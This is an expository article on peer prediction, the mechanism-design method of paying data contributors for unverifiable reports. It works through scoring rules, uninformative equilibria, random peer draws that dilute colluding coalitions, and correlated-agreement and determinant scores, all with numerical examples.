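# Peer prediction against coordinated misreporting: scoring data contributors against randomly chosen peers

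## How to pay for data that cannot be checked

Peer prediction is a way to pay for information that the buyer cannot check. The buyer compares each contribution with someone else's report on the same thing, and sets the payment by a formula under which honest reports earn the most, provided the others are honest too. The method belongs to mechanism design, the part of game theory that looks for rules that would produce the behaviour a designer wants. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) gave the field its name and its first method, with product reviews, grant panels and academic refereeing in mind. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) adds student peer grading and the human preference judgements that AI companies use to train language models to these uses.

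### The buyer's problem

A buyer wants ratings, labels or measurements from many contributors. A contributor can be any person, organisation or program that supplies data and responds to payment. Each contributor privately observes something about the subject, called the *signal*, and then submits a *report*, which may differ from the signal. The buyer sees only the reports and has no *ground truth*, meaning a correct answer known independently of the reports.

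Ground truth can be missing for different reasons. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the examples of side effects that only the patient in a drug trial can feel, the consequences of a policy that nobody adopted, and forecasts for a date the buyer will not live to see. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) discusses truth that exists but costs too much to observe, along with personal preferences, for which there is no truth to find. Miller and colleagues add a less obvious case, in which everyone can see the outcome but the outcome depends on the report. For example, an admissions committee member who can veto a candidate can always make a negative rating agree with the result.

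A contributor who is paid a flat fee per report has no financial reason to look carefully, which takes effort and earns nothing extra. Staff at the discussion site Slashdot, where users earned points for rating comments, noticed ratings arriving faster than anyone could have read the comments. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) studies a newer version of the problem, in which crowd workers hand in labels that a language model produced.

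Contributors can also benefit from lying. Jurca and Faltings (2014), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, collect cases of fake hotel reviews on TripAdvisor and of authors who posted fake reviews of their own books. They also note that a lot of reporting is honest without any incentive, so the flat fee can still yield honest data. But the buyer then relies on goodwill that the fee does nothing to support.

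### Paying for forecasts when the truth comes out

There is a good solution for the easier case in which the buyer eventually learns the answer, and peer prediction borrows its main tool from there. Say a forecaster believes that it will rain tomorrow with probability $p$ and announces a probability $y$. The buyer waits a day and then pays $\ln y$ if it rained and $\ln(1-y)$ if it did not. The forecaster's expected payment is

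$$p \ln y + (1-p)\ln(1-y).$$

The slope of the forecaster's expected score in $y$ is $p/y - (1-p)/(1-y)$, which is zero only at $y = p$, and that point is a maximum. So the forecaster does best by announcing what she believes.

A formula with this property is a *proper scoring rule*. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if announcing the true belief maximises the forecaster's expected score, and strictly proper if no other announcement does equally well. The formula above is the logarithmic rule. Another common choice, the quadratic rule, pays $2y - y^2$ if the event happens and $1 - y^2$ if it does not. *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior* (Witkowski and Parkes) shows that a false announcement under this rule lowers the forecaster's expected payment by exactly $(p-y)^2$. According to the review *Proper scoring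 rules for estimation* (2025), such rules were already used for weather forecasts in the 1970s.

When the outcome is known and payment follows a strictly proper rule, honesty is a *dominant strategy* for a contributor who wants the highest expected payment and does not mind risk. It is best whatever the other contributors do, because their reports do not affect the payment. Lehmann therefore advises against comparing contributors with each other whenever the buyer can find out the truth. The methods that follow are second-best options for when the buyer cannot.

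### Why paying for agreement fails

When there is no ground truth to check answers against, the obvious substitute is to pay people when they agree. Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish built a successful computer game on this principle in 2004. Two players saw the same picture and earned points when their labels matched. The game produced many labels, but players were guessing what the majority would say, so they had no reason to share anything that others were unlikely to know. In Lehmann's example, a player who recognises an Iberian lynx should type "lynx", because the partner probably will not know the species.

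The same thing happens with yes-or-no ratings. Suppose a customer has a bad experience with an eBay seller who has a long, excellent record. The customer should now think a little worse of the seller, but one bad experience does not outweigh the record, so the customer still expects the next customer to be satisfied. If the payment depends on matching the next rating, the customer will report a good experience. The scheme therefore loses the surprising reports, which the data buyer presumably wanted most.

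Agreement pay works under a fairly strong condition, which Zhang, Pennock and colleagues call self-dominating signals. Whatever signal a contributor receives, the same signal must be the most likely one for the peer, the other contributor whose report sets the payment. An example in Witkowski and Parkes satisfies this condition. A digital camera buyer who has a good experience thinks another buyer will be happy with probability 0.76, while one who has a bad experience puts the probability at 0.34. These numbers fall on either side of one half, so paying for matches would be enough. But for products that are mostly good or mostly bad, both numbers can easily fall on the same side, and the condition then fails.

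### Turning the report into a forecast

The eBay customer's belief did move after the bad experience, just not far enough to cross one half. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's idea was to pay for the movement. The buyer treats each report as a forecast of the peer's report and scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule. The steps are:

1. The buyer writes down the *prior*: how likely each level of quality is before anyone reports, and how likely each signal is at each level of quality. The contributors hold the same beliefs, and the buyer knows them (later methods relax this).
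2. Each contributor submits a report without seeing the others.
3. The buyer picks a peer for each contributor, usually at random.
4. Taking the contributor's report at face value, the buyer uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely each possible report from the peer now is. This is the forecast.
5. The buyer looks at what the peer actually reported and pays the contributor the score of the forecast.

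Contributors only say "high" or "low", and the buyer places the corresponding bet for them, so they never have to state a probability or calculate anything.

For this to work, different signals must lead to different forecasts. This condition, called *stochastic relevance*, requires that any two signals a contributor might receive imply different probabilities for at least one of the peer's possible signals. It nearly always holds when both signals depend on the same unknown quality. Two customers' experiences of a product may be independent once its quality is fixed, but because nobody knows the quality, one customer's experience is evidence about it and hence about the other's experience. Miller and colleagues prove that the condition fails only for coincidental combinations of probabilities, and that a small change in the prior makes it hold again.

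Peer prediction can still fail if the designer scores reports against the wrong quantity. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on economic theory research assisted by language models, describes a failed attempt to use it to obtain honest grades. The scheme scored each grader against a quantity designed to be independent of that grader's own signal. The signal therefore had no bearing on the score, and a suitable constant report did at least as well as an honest one.

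Given stochastic relevance, the proof that honest reporting maximizes a contributor's expected payment is short. Suppose the peer reports honestly, and let $g(\cdot \mid s)$ be the distribution of the peer's signal when the contributor's signal is $s$.

- The peer's report then equals the peer's signal, so a contributor with signal $s$ believes that it follows $g(\cdot \mid s)$.
- If the contributor reports $a$, the buyer enters the forecast $g(\cdot \mid a)$. Choosing a report means choosing one forecast from this list.
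- Because the scoring rule is strictly proper, the forecast $g(\cdot \mid s)$ has a higher expected score than any different forecast.
- By stochastic relevance, every report other than $s$ produces a different forecast. So every lie lowers the expected score.

The same argument applies to every contributor, so nobody gains by deviating alone when everyone else reports honestly. This makes honest reporting by everyone a *truthful equilibrium*. The equilibrium is also strict, meaning that anyone who deviates alone loses.

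The proof covers only expected scores. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues point out that it does not apply when a contributor's benefit is not proportional to the score, such as when contributors earn a bonus for passing a cutoff or when a student grader cares only about the final letter grade.

### A worked example

Miller and colleagues illustrate the method with a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. A customer gets a high signal with probability 0.85 if the product is good and 0.45 if it is bad. Before anyone has tried the product, the chance of a high signal is $0.5 \times 0.85 + 0.5 \times 0.45 = 0.65$.

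Now a contributor receives a low signal, which happens with probability 0.35. The probability that the product is good falls from 0.5 to $0.5 \times 0.15 / 0.35 \approx 0.21$. The chance that the peer has a high signal is then

$$0.21 \times 0.85 + 0.79 \times 0.45 \approx 0.54.$$

After a high signal, the probability that the product is good rises to about 0.65, and the probability that the peer also has a high signal is 0.71. Agreement pay fails here because both 0.54 and 0.71 exceed one half. A contributor with a low signal would match an honest peer 54% of the time by lying and 46% of the time by telling the truth.

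Under the logarithmic rule, the buyer pays the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the peer's actual report:

| Contributor's report | Peer reports high | Peer reports low |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High (forecast: 0.71 high) | −0.34 | −1.24 |
| Low (forecast: 0.54 high) | −0.62 | −0.77 |

All the scores are negative because logarithms of probabilities are negative. The buyer can add a constant to every payment, or multiply them all by a positive number to make effort worthwhile, without changing which report is best.

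For the contributor with the low signal, the expected scores are:

- honest report of low: $0.54 \times (-0.62) + 0.46 \times (-0.77) \approx -0.69$
- false report of high: $0.54 \times (-0.34) + 0.46 \times (-1.24) \approx -0.75$

Honesty scores better than lying, even though the peer is more likely than not to report high. (With unrounded probabilities, lying scores −0.76.) The same calculation for a contributor with a high signal gives −0.60 for honesty and −0.67 for lying.

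A contributor still does better by matching the peer's report, but reporting high when the peer reports low now costs more than under agreement pay. Under agreement pay, a contributor should report high as soon as a high report from the peer is more likely than not. Under the scores in the table, the switch to reporting high comes at a probability of about 0.63, which lies between the two beliefs a contributor can hold, 0.54 and 0.71. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, prove that with two possible signals that are positively correlated, any strictly proper rule puts the switching point strictly between the two beliefs.

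The margin for honesty is only 0.06 or 0.07 points here, because a single experience shifts the forecast modestly. I expect this to matter in practice, since an outside reason to lie can easily outweigh such a small margin unless the buyer scales up the payments.

### Honest only if the others are

The proof depends on its assumption that the peer reports honestly. Once the buyer replaces the true outcome with another contributor's report, honesty is still a best reply to an honest peer, but it is no longer a dominant strategy.

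Suppose a contributor in the example becomes convinced that everyone else will report high regardless of what they saw. She is then certain that her peer will report high, so only the first column of the table matters. Reporting high pays −0.34 and reporting low pays −0.62, so she should report high too, whatever her signal. If everyone expects this, everyone reports high, and nobody gains by deviating alone. This is an *uninformative equilibrium*, in which the reports ignore the signals and the buyer learns nothing. Everyone reporting low is another, since reporting low then pays −0.77 and reporting high pays −1.24. Kong and colleagues count between seven and nine equilibria in the two-signal case, including some in which contributors randomise.

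The honest equilibrium does not necessarily pay the most, either. In the example, honest contributors average about −0.63, which is better than the −0.77 from all reporting low but clearly worse than the −0.34 from all reporting high. Jurca and Faltings show that with two signals and a single peer, at least one of the two constant equilibria always pays more than the honest one. People who all give the same answer never disagree, whereas honest customers sometimes do because even a good product has the occasional defect.

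In their example, a customer reporting on a plumber receives 1.54 dollars for a positive report that matches the peer's, 2.62 dollars for a negative report that matches, and nothing otherwise. If the peer is honest, telling the truth earns a customer an expected dollar more than lying, whether the work was good or bad. Honest customers earn about 1.40 dollars on average. If all of them gave positive reports regardless of the work, each would earn 1.54 dollars, and if all gave negative reports, each would earn 2.62 dollars.

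## Drawing the comparison peer at random

The plumber's customers are guaranteed 2.62 dollars each only if all of them give negative reports. Members of a smaller group will sometimes be scored against an honest peer and lose money, and how often that happens depends on how the buyer picks the peers. Picking them at random doesn't change the incentive for honesty, but it makes it much harder for a few friends to profit from an agreement.

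### Why a random peer keeps honesty optimal

Take a contributor with signal $s$ who is considering the report $a$. Write $U_j(a)$ for her expected score if contributor $j$ becomes her peer and reports honestly. If the buyer draws $j$ with probability $w_j$, her expected payment is

$$\sum_j w_j\,U_j(a).$$

The scoring-rule proof gives $U_j(s) > U_j(a)$ for every honest peer $j$ and every false report $a$. Multiplying each of these inequalities by $w_j$ and adding them up gives

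$$\sum_j w_j\,U_j(s) > \sum_j w_j\,U_j(a),$$

so honesty is also best against an honest peer whose identity she does not know. The probabilities do not have to be equal, and she does not have to know them. Even if she suspects that the buyer favours certain peers, honesty is her best reply to each of those peers too.

The argument requires that a contributor's report not affect her probability of being compared with each peer. Suppose a contributor has a low signal. Against Ann, she would earn 1.00 for honesty and 0.90 for lying, and against Bob, 0.60 for honesty and 0.50 for lying. Honesty earns 0.10 more against either peer. But if the buyer compares every "high" report with Ann's and every "low" report with Bob's, the contributor earns 0.60 for the truth and 0.90 for the lie. A buyer could make this mistake by grouping contributors with similar ratings and choosing peers within each group.

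When the peer is drawn at random, honesty only has to be best on average over the draw, not against every single peer. This matters when tastes differ, as in Miller and colleagues' example of action fans and romantic-comedy fans, who will rate the same film differently. The buyer can forecast the report of a randomly drawn viewer, and honesty is best against that forecast. A contributor who knew that her peer was an action fan might still find a profitable lie. They also describe an economist on a review panel who has some idea of what the computer scientists will think. If she does not know whose report will set her score, she may be unable to tell which way to distort her own. Hiding the peer's identity therefore helps even when nobody is colluding.

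### One peer or several

Scoring a report against a single random peer makes the payment depend on chance. A customer who truthfully reports good service from the plumber earns 1.54 dollars with probability 0.87 and nothing otherwise. Her expected pay is 1.34 dollars, with a standard deviation of 0.52. If the buyer instead scores her report against each of ten peers and pays her the average score, her expected pay is still 1.34 dollars, but the standard deviation falls to 0.27.

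The incentive is the same because the average score is the same weighted sum as before, with $w_j$ now a share of the payment instead of a probability. In *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size*, Han and colleagues (2025) use this fact to remove the lottery from their analysis. They pay each contributor the average score against everyone else, which leaves expected pay unchanged.

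Using more peers cannot remove all of the risk. In the plumber example, the standard deviation never falls below 0.23. There is a 4% chance that the plumber is bad and the customer was lucky, in which case most of her peers will contradict her. Miller and colleagues recommend averaging mainly for contributors who dislike risk, since the proof of honesty assumes that contributors care only about expected pay. *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment* (Shnayder and Parkes, 2016) compares payment schemes on three million peer assessments from the online-course platform edX. It links variable scores to unfairness and to how well participants learn.

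So drawing peers at random is useful when comparing every contributor with every other is expensive, and unnecessary otherwise. In *Infochain*, Goel, van Schreven and colleagues (2019) built a peer-scored reporting system on the Ethereum blockchain, where users pay for every computation. Drawing one peer per contributor was cheaper than using all of them, but drawing several could cost more than using all of them, because the program had to track which peers it had already drawn.

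The buyer could instead score a report against the *average report* of several peers. An average of many reports is easier to predict than a single one, so the buyer's forecast puts a lot of probability on a narrow range and very little outside it. Since the usual scoring rules pay according to the probability that the forecast gave to the actual result, Miller and colleagues warn that averaging the reports can make pay more variable.

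There is an exception, which *Truthful Linear Regression* uses for data given as zeros and ones. *Truthful Linear Regression* (2015) pays a contributor

$$1 - 2(p - 2pq + q^2),$$

where $p$ is the peer's report and $q$ is the forecast probability of a one. Because $p$ appears only to the first power, putting in the average of several reports gives exactly the average of the separate scores.

With a curved formula, averaging the scores from individual peers gives a different result from scoring against the peers' averaged reports. In *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics*, Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes tested a score equal to the logarithm of a ratio: the share of peers who gave the same report, divided by that report's share in the whole population. They simulated a population whose members gradually switch to whatever strategy has been scoring higher.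 With unlimited peers per task, the population in their two-answer examples moved to honesty from every starting point. With 16 peers, giving the same answer every time became attractive once enough others were doing it. Online courses typically have only three to five students assess each piece of work, so a teacher who wants steadier scores should score each report against several peers separately and average the results, rather than average the peers' reports before scoring.

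### Running the draw

A buyer can run the draw as follows:

1. Collect all the reports on a task and keep them sealed until the last one is in.
2. For each contributor, take her own name and the names of her known affiliates off the list of possible peers.
3. Draw the peers with a random number that nobody could have predicted while reporting was open.
4. Score each report against the report of its peer.
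5. Pay the contributors. If the money has to come from other contributors, charge each of them only for a payment that she cannot affect.

Reports are sealed in step 1 because a contributor who has seen her peer's report can choose the better-paid report without using her own signal. If the peer called the plumber bad, a negative report earns 2.62 dollars and a positive one earns nothing, whatever the service was like. Jurca and Faltings prove that no payment rule can prevent this. Once a contributor knows all the other reports, the payment for each report she could make is fixed, so which one pays more cannot depend on the service she received.

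Answers are harder to keep sealed on a blockchain, where everyone can read everything. In *Infochain*, contributors first publish an encrypted fingerprint of their answer, then reveal the answer after everyone has published a fingerprint or time has run out. The system discards any answer that doesn't match its fingerprint.

Sealing reports is a drawback when later contributors could have learned from earlier ones. As a compromise, Miller and colleagues suggest that the buyer collect reports in small batches, compare contributors only within a batch, and publish each batch once it is complete. Each batch is a ring in which, for example, contributor 8 is scored against 9, 9 against 10, and 10 against 8. But if contributors know the order of the ring, 8 knows which contributor to coordinate with, so I would shuffle each ring after its reports are in.

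The averaging argument still holds with the exclusions in step 2, because the exclusions depend on who the contributors are, not on what they report. But they only work for ties that the buyer knows about.

Generating the random number in step 3 is not trivial, because a program on a public blockchain cannot keep its starting number secret, and anyone who works out that number can work out the peers. Goel and colleagues take the starting number from a block's timestamp and difficulty level, which the operators who add blocks to the chain could in principle manipulate. They argue that an operator has no reason to cheat, since cheating would risk the normal earnings from adding blocks, but they concede that this argument fails if the payments at stake exceed those earnings.

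### Why the draw should come after the reports

Miller and colleagues proposed a random and delayed draw to make collusion harder to coordinate. They saw that a contributor can gain by knowing what a friendly peer will report. They left open whether that gain would outweigh the friend's losses when the friend is scored against an honest peer.

Suppose that, under the plumber payments, Carol knows Dave will be her peer, while Dave's own peer is an honest stranger. Carol and Dave agree to always give negative reports. Carol's expected pay rises from 1.40 dollars to 2.62, a gain of 1.22, while Dave's falls from 1.40 to 0.66, a loss of 0.75. Carol can therefore make up Dave's loss and still keep 47 cents of her gain. If they are each other's peers, both expect to earn 2.62 dollars and need no side payment.

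Suppose the buyer instead draws peers at random from 100 contributors after the reports are in. The chance that Carol's peer is Dave is then 1 in 99. If the two still follow their plan, each expects to earn about 0.67 dollars, less than half of what they would have expected from reporting honestly.

All this assumes that contributors cannot influence the draw. In academic reviewing they often can, because reviewers bid for papers and the bids affect who reviews what. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) models strangers who use such bids to get assigned to one another's papers. In its simulation of 20,000 participants, 68% could sustain collusion when the effort equaled 40% of the benefit, the paper's figure for handwritten work. With machine assistance, the effort fell to 8% of the benefit and the share rose to 92%. I would not read these simulated shares as estimates of how many reviewers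 cheat, but they suggest that a buyer who lets contributors choose their tasks should not assume the draw is random.

### How the draw dilutes a coalition

Suppose that $m$ of $n$ contributors agree in advance to give the same report, and that everybody else is honest. A member's peer comes from the $n-1$ other contributors, of whom $m-1$ are members. With a uniform draw, the probability that the peer is also a member, called the *coalition share*, is

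$$q = \frac{m-1}{n-1}.$$

Two friends are enough for coordinated misreporting if they are fixed partners, because the coalition share $q$ is then 1. Drawing each contributor's peer at random from 100 contributors reduces the friends' $q$ to about 0.01.

The thresholds below show how large $q$ must be before the agreement works. They are a new calculation from the plumber payments of Jurca and Faltings, who do not give these figures.

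Start with a coalition that always reports negative. Members who had bad service would report negative anyway, so only a member who had good service is tempted to leave. An honest peer will contradict her with probability 0.87. Her expected pay is:

- if she keeps to the agreement: $2.62q + 0.13 \times 2.62\,(1-q)$
- if she reports honestly: $0.87 \times 1.54\,(1-q)$

Compared with reporting honestly, keeping to the agreement loses her about one dollar (1.34 minus 0.34) when her peer is honest and gains her 2.62 dollars when her peer is a fellow member. She therefore keeps to it when $2.62q > 1.00(1-q)$, which means $q > 1.00/3.62 \approx 0.28$. Among 100 contributors, the group needs at least 29 members to meet this condition.

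In a coalition that always reports positive, members who had bad service are tempted to break the agreement. An honest peer will report positive with probability 0.39, so keeping to the agreement again costs about a dollar against an honest peer (1.60 minus 0.60), but it earns only 1.54 dollars against a fellow member. The threshold rises to $1.00/2.54 \approx 0.39$, or 40 members.

A coalition can be stable even if its members would earn more when everyone is honest. Under universal honesty, each contributor averages 1.404 dollars. In a coalition that always reports negative, a member is scored against an honest peer with probability $1-q$, and that peer reports negative a quarter of the time. Her average pay is $2.62q + 0.655(1-q)$, which exceeds 1.404 only if $q$ is above about 0.38. For a coalition that always reports positive, the average is $1.54q + 1.155(1-q)$, and the threshold is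 about 0.65.

| Agreed report | Holds together above | Members needed out of 100 | Beats universal honesty above | Members needed out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always negative | $q \approx 0.28$ | 29 | $q \approx 0.38$ | 39 |
| Always positive | $q \approx 0.39$ | 40 | $q \approx 0.65$ | 66 |

Multiplying all the payments by the same number does not change these thresholds, because it scales gains and losses equally. To raise them, a buyer has to change the ratio between the payments, recruit more honest contributors, or identify coalition members. For example, if 40 of 100 contributors are members, then 39 of each member's 99 possible peers are also members, a coalition share of 0.39. If the buyer can identify 20 of those 39 for each member and exclude them as possible peers, the share drops to 19 in 79, or 0.24, which is too low to sustain the agreement to report negative.

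The calculation so far covers only coalitions that always give the same report. Han and colleagues show that more elaborate strategies would not let a smaller group gain, provided there are two possible signals and the group makes its agreement before anyone has seen a signal. They find the exact size up to which no group can make some member better off than under universal honesty without making another member worse off, even if members report randomly or use different strategies from one another. The plumber payments meet the conditions of their theorem, which gives a limit of 38 of 100 contributors, in agreement with the table.

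The paper's example uses different numbers. Two thirds of contributors receive a high signal, and payments follow the quadratic rule. Honest contributors average 0.63 points, while a coalition of 40 that always reports high averages about 0.68. The theorem implies that such a coalition needs at least 28 of the 100 contributors to profit. (The paper gives 27, but a coalition of that size still averages slightly less than honest contributors would.) The two examples lead to similar figures despite their different payments, though two examples don't establish a general rule.

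I find the lower threshold, 0.28, more worrying than the higher one. By the same inequality, once 28 other contributors always report negative, even an outsider who had good service earns more by reporting negative too. So the coalition does not need to recruit anyone else, as long as people notice which report earns more. The simulations by Shnayder and colleagues show this kind of drift. Under simple agreement pay, some populations that started at least half honest ended with everyone giving the same answer. The original method of Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser did not do well either. In one simulated setting, where most signals were high, far more starting points led to a constant answer than to honesty.

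### Charging contributors for each other's payments

Many buyers want the payments to add up to zero, for instance to avoid inflation when the payments are points. Miller and colleagues achieve this with as few as three contributors. Each contributor receives her own score and pays for somebody else's. She must not be able to affect the score she pays for, or she would have a reason to lower it. She therefore cannot pay for the score of anyone who is scored against her report.

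This can fail when peers are drawn independently. If Ann happens to be everyone else's peer, all their scores depend on her report, so there is no score she could pay for. An easy fix is to shuffle all the contributors into a circle after the reports are in. Each contributor is scored against the next person in the circle and also pays for that person's score, which depends only on the reports of people further along. Each contributor's peer is still equally likely to be any of the others, so the formula for $q$ does not change.

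Honest contributors who are equally well informed now expect to break even. Less well-informed ones expect a loss, and anyone can lose on a particular task. Miller and colleagues therefore suggest collecting a deposit in advance, so that contributors who lose cannot refuse to pay. Since no one earns anything on average for their effort, a buyer who wants to cover that effort has to add a flat fee, which does not affect the incentive for honesty.

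Balanced payments remove the reward for moving to the uninformative equilibrium, but they don't remove the equilibrium itself. If all the plumber's customers report negative, each receives 2.62 dollars and pays 2.62 dollars, so they gain nothing over universal honesty. But no customer can gain by abandoning the collusion alone, because what they pay does not depend on their own report.

In this example, balancing the budget lets smaller coalitions profit. Suppose 35 of 100 contributors form a coalition and always report negative. Without balancing, each member averages 1.33 dollars, less than the 1.40 they would earn if everyone were honest, so they would have been better off not forming the coalition. With balancing, members' net gain depends on how much they earn compared with the people whose scores they pay for. Honest outsiders are often scored against members and earn less than the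 members do. Under the circle arrangement, each member gains about 13 cents net per report, and each outsider loses about 7 cents. Miller and colleagues noted that balanced payments prevent all contributors from gaining together, but were unsure whether a subset could profit at the expense of the rest. With these payments it can, and it needs only about 29 members instead of 39. A buyer worried about coalitions may prefer to fund the payments from outside.

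### Where the draw stops helping

If every contributor joins the agreement, $m = n$ and $q = 1$. Drawing the peer at random then makes no difference, because none of the peers are honest.

The draw also helps little when few people report on the same task. The $n$ in the formula counts the contributors from whom the buyer can draw a peer, which may be far fewer than the platform has users. Suppose two friends agree to always report negative:

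- With five contributors on the task, $q$ is 0.25, and a friend who had good service does better by breaking the agreement.
- With four, $q$ is 0.33. The agreement holds, although it earns each of them 1.31 dollars and universal honesty would have earned 1.40.
- With three, $q$ is 0.50, and each of them earns 1.64 dollars.

Online courses normally assign three to five assessors to each piece of work, so two friends in the same group may be enough for coordinated misreporting.

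Assigning contributors to tasks at random would keep the coalition share low even when few people do each task. If a platform with 1,000 contributors sends three random ones to each task, a member of a 50-person coalition has a coalition share of 49 in 999, or about 0.05. This works only if members cannot tell when they share a task, since otherwise they could collude on just those tasks. It also requires that anyone can do any task, and Goel and colleagues object to random assignment because people may get questions they know nothing about. Only a plumber's customers can rate the plumber, so a platform cannot choose the raters at random, and a group of friends can all decide to hire the same plumber.

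Finally, the formula counts accounts, and one person may own several. If 20 honest customers rate the plumber, an owner with 14 accounts has, without recruiting anyone, a coalition share of 13 in 33, above the 0.38 threshold.

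## Choosing the score and the size of the payment

The original method works only if the buyer knows the prior, and few buyers do. But a buyer with many similar tasks, such as a thousand photographs to label, can instead compare reports across tasks. If two contributors' reports match more often on the same photograph than on different photographs, the reports presumably contain information about the photographs.

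### Rewarding agreement beyond chance

*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) introduced this comparison for yes-or-no questions. A worker who calls every image clean without looking agrees perfectly with anyone else who does the same. The buyer cannot distinguish this from agreement between two people who looked by checking a single image, but can use several images to estimate how much agreement to expect anyway and subtract it.

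The usual name for the resulting score, *correlated agreement*, comes from Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, who extended it to more than two answers. In its simplest form, the buyer scores a report as follows:

1. Draw a peer at random from the other contributors who did the same task.
2. Add 1 if the two reports on that task agree.
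3. Pick another of the peer's tasks at random.
4. Subtract 1 if the contributor's report on the first task agrees with the peer's report on the second.

The buyer can average over all the possible choices in step 3 to make the score less random. Kong, Ma and Wu (2019), in *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust*, write the average for $N$ shared tasks as

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[a_i=b_i]\;-\;\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\mathbf{1}[a_i=b_j],$$

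where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two contributors' reports on task $i$, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Say Alice reports high, high, low, low on four tasks and Bob reports high, high, low, high. They agree on three of the four tasks. Of the 12 ways to pair a report of Alice's with Bob's report on a different task, 5 agree. Alice's score is $3/4 - 5/12 \approx 0.33$.

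Now suppose that high and low signals are equally common and that two honest contributors agree on 80% of tasks. The expected scores are:

| Contributor | Peer | Agreement on the same task | Agreement across tasks | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | Honest | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Always high | Honest | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always high | Always high | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Swaps high and low | Honest | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
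| Swaps high and low | Swaps high and low | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Constant reports always earn zero. The uninformative equilibrium still exists, because every strategy earns zero against a peer who always reports high. But it now pays less than honesty, whereas with the plumber's payments it paid more. The last row is a relabelling, which earns the same as honesty here, as it can under almost any score.

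The subtraction also fixes the case where agreement pay failed. In Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's example, a customer with a bad experience expected her peer to report high with probability 0.54, so agreement pay rewarded lying. Under correlated agreement, a false high report earns $0.54 - 0.65 = -0.11$ on average, because 65% of the reports on other products are also high. The honest low report earns $0.46 - 0.35 = 0.11$. Less is subtracted for a rare answer because it matches fewer reports on other products, so the buyer still receives surprising reports.

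When a task has more than two possible answers, an exact match can be the wrong test. Students who grade essays as excellent, good or poor may often split between "excellent" and "good" on the same essay. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues count two answers as agreeing whenever they occur together on the same task more often than on different tasks. The buyer has to know which pairs of answers do, but not how strongly they are correlated. Under this rule, two answers can be interchangeable. If "excellent" and "good" each count as agreeing with both "excellent" and "good" but never with "poor", a student loses nothing by reporting one instead of the other. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) restates the condition for honesty to be strictly best as the requirement that no two answers have the same pattern of agreements.

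Even without that condition, the score satisfies informed truthfulness, which means that no set of strategies pays more in equilibrium than honesty, and reporting without looking at the task pays strictly less. A buyer who does not know the correlations can estimate them from the reports on many tasks, but then the guarantee is only approximate.

All of this assumes that the tasks look alike to contributors before they start. If some photographs are visibly darker than others, contributors can earn a positive score by coordinating their reports on brightness.

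### Paying for information

Subtracting chance agreement works for a general reason. A contributor who misreports alters her signal in some way, such as by ignoring it, swapping the answers or adding noise. None of these changes can make her report more informative about the peer's report than the signal itself. So if the payment measures how much one report reveals about the other, she cannot do better than to report her signal. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) brought this idea into peer prediction in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* and later turned it into a general method. As Aznag and colleagues state it, the expected payment must be zero for unrelated reports, and garbling a report must never raise it.

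The standard measure with these properties is Shannon's *mutual information*,

$$\sum_{a,b} P(a,b)\,\log_2\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)},$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that the contributor reports $a$ and the peer reports $b$ on the same task. In the balanced example, two honest contributors share 0.28 bits per task. If one of them randomly flips a tenth of her reports, this drops to 0.17 bits. Her correlated-agreement score drops as well, from 0.30 to 0.24, and Kong, Ma and Wu interpret that score as a kind of mutual information too.

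The buyer sees only a limited number of reports, not the probabilities. With a fixed number of tasks, no payment rule equals Shannon's measure on average in every case, and an estimate that is wrong on average can reward the wrong behaviour. For example, if the buyer puts the observed frequencies from two tasks into the formula, it gives one bit whenever each contributor reported high once and low once, even if they disagreed both times. A contributor who reports high and then low without looking gets this bit whenever her honest peer's two reports differ, which is half the time. If she reports honestly, she gets it only 34% of the time, because her own two signals are often the same.

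### The determinant score

Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, found a measure of information that the buyer can estimate correctly from a few tasks. The buyer splits the tasks into two groups and, for each group, makes a table of how often each combination of reports occurred. The score is the product of the determinants of the two tables.

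Suppose that Alice and Bob label eight photographs, four in each group. The rows are Alice's reports (high, low) and the columns are Bob's:

$$M_1=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad M_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The determinant of a two-by-two table is the product of the counts of matching reports minus the product of the counts of conflicting ones. Here it is $2\cdot1-1\cdot0=2$ for the first group and $1\cdot2-0\cdot1=2$ for the second, so Alice's score is 4. If she had reported high on all eight photographs, the bottom row of each table would contain only zeros, so her score would be 0.

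On average, the determinant of each table is proportional to the determinant of the table of probabilities, which is $0.4\cdot0.4-0.1\cdot0.1=0.15$ in the balanced example. Because the two groups contain different tasks, the average product of their determinants is proportional to $0.15^2$. If Alice randomly flips a tenth of her reports, she multiplies the determinant by $0.9\cdot0.9-0.1\cdot0.1=0.8$, and her expected score falls by 36%. Garbling her reports can never multiply the determinant by a number larger than 1 in absolute value.

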